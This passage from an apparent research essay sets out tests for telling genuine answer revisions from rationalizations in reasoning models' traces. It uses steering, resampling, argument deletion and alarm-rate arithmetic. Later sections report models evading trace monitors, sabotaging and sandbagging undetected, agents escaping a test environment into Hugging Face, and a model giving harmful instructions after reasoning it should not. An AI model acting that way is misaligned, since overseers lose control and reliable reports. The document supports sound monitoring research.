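Every steered run needs comparison runs on the same question, from the same step and with the same strength.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No steering, with fresh samples | Answers that would have changed by chance |
| Random vectors of the same length | Changes caused by general disruption |
| A vector for an unrelated decision | Changes that any meaningful direction would cause |
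| A vector towards Mars | A push that only drives the model away from Jupiter |
| The same vector at an unrelated step | An effect that has nothing to do with the revision |

The matching control for the removal test is to remove the component along a random direction. In both tests, the investigator has to stop steering before the model answers, but the change could still come from either the written text or the altered activations behind it. Running the finished text through an unsteered copy of the model distinguishes the two, because the copy recomputes all the activations.

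The investigator should choose the steering layer and strength using questions other than the one being tested. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) selects its settings on validation data and compares each steered response with an unsteered one on the same held-out problem. Strength needs particular care, since a model steered too strongly may abandon Jupiter simply because it can no longer reason. When Cheng and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B towards lower confidence, a strength of 0.25 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, while 0.5 reduced it by about 41 points.

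If steering changes nothing, the vector may have missed the relevant activations. The investigator should first show that the vector can move forced answers between B and D on other traces, and treat the test as failed if it can't.

### The nearest study so far

No published study appears to have run this test on verdicts that a reasoning model overturned by itself. Cheng and colleagues came closest. They steered their three reasoning models from points partway through a trace where the model had just proposed an answer, using a vector for confidence rather than for a particular answer. To build the vector, they asked the models after each proposed answer how sure they were, then subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence.

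Lowering confidence at a single token raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, while raising confidence reduced it by 22 to 34 points.

Answers changed much less. In one test, the model had just proposed a wrong answer to a question that it could sometimes get right. In the other, it had proposed the right answer to a question that it sometimes got wrong. Adding up the three models, and steering every token from the proposal onward, gives these results:

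| Condition | Wrong proposals that ended right | Right proposals that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence lowered | 18% | 11% |
| No steering | 16% | 9% |
| Confidence raised | 13% | 7% |

Each difference from the unsteered runs is small enough to be due to chance, although the pattern makes sense because a less confident model changes its answer more often in both directions. The researchers also caution that steering along this direction can control backtracking even if models don't normally use the direction as much.

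Testing a revised answer would require the same mid-trace design with a steering vector for the abandoned answer. It would also require traces in which the model can be shown to have held that answer before changing it. Those traces may be scarce, because most of the models' proposals in this study repeated an answer they had already given.

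## Weighing the evidence in one case and across many

Steering requires access to activations and many controls, so most investigators will have to do without it. They can instead run three less demanding tests in a fixed order to reach one of four findings: misreading, genuine revision, rationalization or undetermined.

Before running them, the investigator reads the trace and notes the stated reason for D and any plausible outside cause. For the planets question, the stated reason is the point about spin and the possible outside cause is the stray tag.

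1. Force the model to answer after each step, with the options in at least two orders. If it answers D from the first word on, it never switched from B, and the finding is misreading. If it answers B until the trace challenges Mercury, that rules out a misreading. Anything less stable leaves the early verdict unconfirmed, and the finding is undetermined.
2. Delete the point about spin and everything that depends on it, then have the model continue many times without returning to that point. If B comes back, and filler in place of an unrelated sentence doesn't have the same effect, that rules out a decision for D that needed no argument. If D survives, the model didn't need the stated reason. If filler also restores B, the test has failed.
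3. Remove the tag from the prompt and run the question many times from the start. If D stays as common as before, the model didn't need the tag. If D becomes rarer, the tag contributed.

Forced answering goes first because it is cheap. The results of the other two tests only make sense together:

| | D stays without the tag | D becomes rarer without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| **B returns without the argument** | Genuine revision | Genuine revision, with the tag as a contributing cause |
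| **D survives without the argument** | Undetermined | Rationalization, if the trace doesn't disclose the tag |

In the top right cell, the tag may have prompted the model to reconsider its answer, or it may have shaped the argument, as hints did in the traces Macar and colleagues call "nudged". Either way, the argument changed the answer, so this is a revision, but the record should include the tag.

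The bottom left cell is undetermined because its result could come from silent reasoning about spin, from a cause that nobody varied, or from a tag and an argument that were each enough to produce D. The investigator can check the last possibility by removing the tag and the argument at the same time.

Two kinds of case don't fit the four findings well. In the first, a finding of misreading settles whether the model changed its mind, but the trace may still be a rationalization of an answer of D that was there from the start, so the other two tests can be worth running. In the second, the model switches its answer at the end without supporting the switch, so the investigator has no argument to delete. The reasoning in the trace supports B, so it is neither revision nor rationalization, and the finding has to be undetermined even if the tag caused the switch. The investigator should explain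 this in a note.

### When tests conflict or activations are missing

Many conflicts between test results disappear once the investigator checks what each test measured. If a sentence only announces a calculation, forcing an answer right after it can give a different result from letting the model continue, and both results can be correct. When resampling has an effect but a handwritten edit doesn't, the resampling result deserves more weight, because models often ignore text they didn't write.

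A test that failed its control provides no evidence, whatever its result. If two sound tests of the same thing still disagree after fresh runs, the finding is undetermined. Taking a majority vote among tests would be a mistake because several can share the same flaw.

The three tests can still be run without access to activations, because they don't use a probe. The investigator only needs to be able to supply the beginning of a trace and have the model continue it, which anyone can do with an open model.

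If a service accepts a prompt but not a partial trace, the investigator can ask for an immediate answer many times, as a rough substitute for forcing an answer before the first word of the trace. If the model answers D without reasoning, there may be no change to explain. The investigator can also remove the tag but can't delete the argument, so the result identifies only a column of the table, not a row. If the tag matters, the explanation could be either rationalization or a revision that the tag set off, so the finding stays undetermined.

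### One case in numbers

The procedure treats each result as a yes or a no. A likelihood ratio also takes account of how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | revision) / P(result | rationalization)

The numbers in this example, which uses the planets case, are invented. The investigator starts with a 30% probability that the probe misread the model, 50% that the model genuinely revised its answer, and 20% that it held B until the tag moved it to D and then rationalized. For each test, the table gives the probability of the observed result under each explanation.

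| | Misreading | Genuine revision | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that forced answers give B up to step 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after that result | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| Chance that deleting the argument restores B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after that result | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| Chance that removing the tag makes D rarer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
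| Probability after that result | 5% | 83% | 12% |

To get from one row of probabilities to the next, the investigator multiplies each probability by the chance below it and rescales the products to add up to 100%. The forced answers nearly rule out a misreading but don't change the odds between revision and rationalization. The result of deleting the argument favours revision by 8 to 1, and the result of removing the tag favours rationalization by 3 to 1, so together they still favour revision.

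The investigator should set the threshold for a finding of genuine revision beforehand. If the threshold is 90%, this case, at 83%, is undetermined.

The final probability of a genuine revision is also only as accurate as the chances in the table. If deleting the argument restored B in 30% of rationalizations instead of 10%, that probability would be 66%. An investigator can estimate these chances by running the tests on traces with a known cause, such as those where a planted hint changed the answer. But planted hints may be easier to detect than natural causes, which would make the tests seem more accurate than they are.

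### Why related tests count for less

The calculation assumes that, under each explanation, one result doesn't make another more likely. This is a reasonable approximation when one test edits the trace and another edits the prompt, but not when two tests can go wrong for the same reason.

Suppose an investigator deletes the argument about spin in two slightly different ways and the answer remains D both times. Each result has a 90% chance under rationalization and a 20% chance under genuine revision, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of rationalization. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 20.

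But if the model genuinely revised its answer, D probably survived the first deletion because the model worked out the point about spin silently. It will probably do so again. Say the chance of a second survival, given the first, is 90% under revision and 95% under rationalization. The second ratio is then 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, and the two together give 4.75. Starting from even odds, the probability of rationalization is 83%, compared with 95% if the investigator treats the tests as independent. (These numbers are invented too.)

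Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, scored 12,004 traces for five kinds of mismatch between a model's activations and its text. The scores for two of them, "contradictory states" and "premature convergence", had a correlation of 0.937. An investigator who treated a flag for each as separate evidence would count nearly the same observation twice.

### Disagreement as an alarm

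Someone who supervises too many traces to examine them all needs a signal for choosing among them. Disagreement between a readout and the text is an obvious candidate. Li, Yang and colleagues measured how common it is in nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning questions.

The researchers decoded the model's state after each step with a logit lens, which passes a layer's activations through the model's output stage to estimate how likely each word is. They counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and compared this measure with whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended heavily on the questions, ranging from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a graph-planning task to 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro.

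The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping classes. They classed 58.0% as "confabulated" continuation, which they describe as text that a model goes on writing after its answer has stabilized. Their criterion is looser than this description, because it requires only that the readout and the text disagree at a step and that the probability of the correct answer change by less than 0.02 between adjacent steps. A step would also meet it if the text had already named the correct answer but the readout stayed near zero.

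In a follow-up on 1,704 of these steps, the committed answer never changed, but the definition nearly guarantees this because it selects steps where the probability barely moves. A more convincing test replaced the text of such steps with text from another trace. This changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while the same replacement elsewhere in the original trace lowered it by about 2 points. On one set of logic questions, however, replacing the supposedly idle steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

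The measure follows only the correct answer, which is its main limit for studying overturned verdicts. On the planets question, it would track Jupiter and show nothing about Mercury. If a model was certain of Mercury and its text hadn't yet mentioned Jupiter, the measure would even count that as agreement. The 58.0% is therefore not a rate of rationalization, and the study can't show how often models abandon an early answer.

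It does show that mismatches are common, occurring at nearly four steps in ten, so an alarm that went off at every one would be useless. An overturned verdict is a narrower signal, because it requires the readout to name one answer and the model to give another. Even so, it can only be a reason to run more tests.

### Ten thousand traces

How useful the alarm is depends on how many overturned verdicts are rationalizations. Nobody knows that figure for ordinary use, so these numbers are assumptions:

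- Of 10,000 traces, 1,000 end with an overturned verdict.
- Of those 1,000, 50 are rationalizations. The other 950 are misreadings, genuine revisions or chance.
- A second test flags 80% of the rationalizations and 10% of the other overturned verdicts.

| Policy | Alarms | Rationalizations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every overturned verdict | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
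| Alarm only after the second test | 135 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The second test removes nine tenths of the false alarms but also loses ten real cases. Most of the remaining alarms are still false, even though the test is right about 90% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the test could flag at most about 4% of the innocent cases.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 50 of the 1,000 overturned verdicts are rationalizations. If only 10 were, about 7% of the alarms after the second test would be right, compared with two thirds if 200 were.

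These figures also require the second test's errors to be independent of the first's. Another probe trained on the same final answers would tend to repeat the errors that produced the overturned verdicts. If it flagged 60% of the 950 innocent cases, fewer than 7% of its 610 alarms would be right, hardly better than with no second test.

Both policies miss the familiar form of rationalization, in which the model defends its early answer to the end. If 200 of the other 9,000 traces were of this kind, there would be 250 rationalizations in total. Flagging every overturned verdict would catch 50 of them, and the stricter policy would catch 40.

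The choice between the policies depends on what an alarm triggers. 950 false alarms are tolerable if each one only makes a computer run forced answers, but probably not if each one interrupts a person or stops a model's work. Resampling 1,000 traces 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, so it makes sense to rule out the obvious misreadings with forced answers first.

OpenAI monitors its own models with layers like these. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes come first, reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record and decide whether a person should step in. When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents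 had escaped their test environment. The replay shows how fast the system detected a known attack, but it doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms.

Reading the trace can also make a reviewer worse at detecting violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The institute warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which is another case of dependent tests. Exame also mentions experiments in which reading the trace helped a monitor, so this result doesn't justify withholding traces altogether.

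### An early refusal that becomes compliance

Such alarms matter most for safety decisions, which often have no reference answer. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key and says the cabinet is theirs. A probe predicts a refusal. In its trace, the model considers the risk of theft, then notes that the user owns the cabinet, and it explains how to open it. People may disagree about whether the model should have helped, but they can still find out what changed its decision.

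Misreading is a particular risk here, because a model can recognize harm without being about to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for signs of safety concern while a medical model was still reading a request. It found them for 11 of 14 harmful requests that the model refused, all six harmful requests that it answered, and none of 20 harmless ones. If a probe meant to detect refusal had instead learned to detect concern, it would wrongly indicate an early refusal for the six requests that the model answered.

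Readouts can also fail in the other direction. *First Token Matters* (2026) used a logit lens on reasoning models and found that, at the start of a trace, the deep layers suppress words like "Sorry" whether or not the model later refuses, and favour words like "Okay" that open the reasoning. A readout based on those words could make the usual opening look like a decision to comply.

The reliability of a reading also depends on how far into the trace it is taken. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would refuse, which counted as the safe response. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were right with the share of actual refusals that the probe found. For s1.1-7B, a small model trained on maths and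 science problems, F1 rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace.

If both shares were 50% at the start, half of all predicted refusals would end in compliance, and a weak probe would be enough to explain most of those. Reading the trace is no better, since on one set of requests GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from the trace and the probe scored 69. In one case, the model reasoned that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the instructions anyway. Chan and colleagues tested only models that had no safety training after learning to reason, and they caution that their probes show only a correlation.

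Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, got stronger early readings from four other open models. Their probes ranked eventual refusals above compliances with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 at the first token of the trace. The paper also contains a test that suits overturned refusals well. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever the stance changed, the researchers cut the trace before and after the change, generated 100 final responses from each cut, and compared the refusal rates q:

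shift = s × (q after − q before)

Here, s is +1 if the text moves towards refusal and −1 if it moves towards compliance, so a positive shift means the decision moved in the same direction as the text. The comparison needs a judge that can recognize a refusal, but no one has to know the right decision.

Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces contained a change of stance. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the response, and about three quarters came when the model was already refusing at least 95% or at most 5% of the time. When a change had a significant effect, it nearly always shifted the response in the direction indicated by the text.

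Ri and colleagues go further, saying that the trace largely serves as post-hoc rationalization. Part of their evidence is that when they cut a trace short and generated several responses from that point, the responses nearly always agreed, even when the cut came only 20% of the way through. If the model answers straight after the cut, as their description suggests, this agreement shows a clear preference at that point. It doesn't show whether the preference lasted, because a model that refused every time at 20% and complied every time at 100% would get the same result on their measure.

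There is also evidence that the written trace carries part of the decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B away from refusing. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original trace, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new trace under steering. After the steering stopped, the new trace alone preserved 48% of that last effect.

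In the filing cabinet case, the investigator generates many responses at each cut and has several classifiers label them. The refusal rate might be 90% before the first word, 85% just before the sentence about ownership and 20% just after it (invented figures). The shift is then −1 × (0.20 − 0.85) = 0.65, so the model was inclined to refuse at first and its decision changed at the sentence about ownership.

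The next test is harder here than in the planets example because the stated reason comes from the prompt. If the investigator deletes it from the trace, the model can still get it from the request. So the investigator has to resample until the trace no longer mentions ownership, and separately check how the model responds to a request that leaves ownership out. If the refusal rate then returns to about 80%, the claim of ownership mattered.

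The last test removes a suspected outside cause, such as a hidden instruction never to disappoint a customer. If the model still complies without that instruction, the finding is genuine revision. If the model had complied with or without an argument about ownership, but refused again once the instruction was removed, the finding would be rationalization.

Responses that help with only part of a request can distort all these rates, because one classifier may label them refusals and another compliance. Counting them separately is better. A genuine revision can also lead to unsafe behavior. If a thief claims to own the cabinet and the model complies because it accepts the claim, it has still revised its decision for the reason it gives.

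Some refusals disappear without any argument. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin and colleagues, 2025), as Ri and colleagues summarize it, found that in many poorly aligned reasoning models, refusal intention stays strong through most of the trace, then drops sharply just before the response. This resembles a final switch of answer with no supporting argument, so the investigator should take several readings over the last few tokens.

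### How far to trust the traces of current frontier models

Most of these experiments used small open models, and the traces of the most capable models may be weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its reasoning trace better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage, and it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

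OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. But the decline also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of Astra's system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra altered its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Being able to alter a trace on request doesn't show that the model does so unasked. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

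A trace that doesn't mention a cue is stronger evidence that the model didn't follow it if the model usually mentions the cues it follows. Suppose a model mentions a cue in 70% of the cases where it followed one, and never otherwise. The absence of a mention then multiplies the odds that it followed the cue by 0.3. If the model mentions such cues only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, the factor is 0.75, and the absence is very weak evidence that the model didn't follow the cue.

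Removing the cue and rerunning the prompt doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so this test remains more useful than tests that do, provided the model doesn't behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Deleting a stated reason works only if the model has written one, and Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at its highest reasoning settings, contained only tool calls and no reasoning text.
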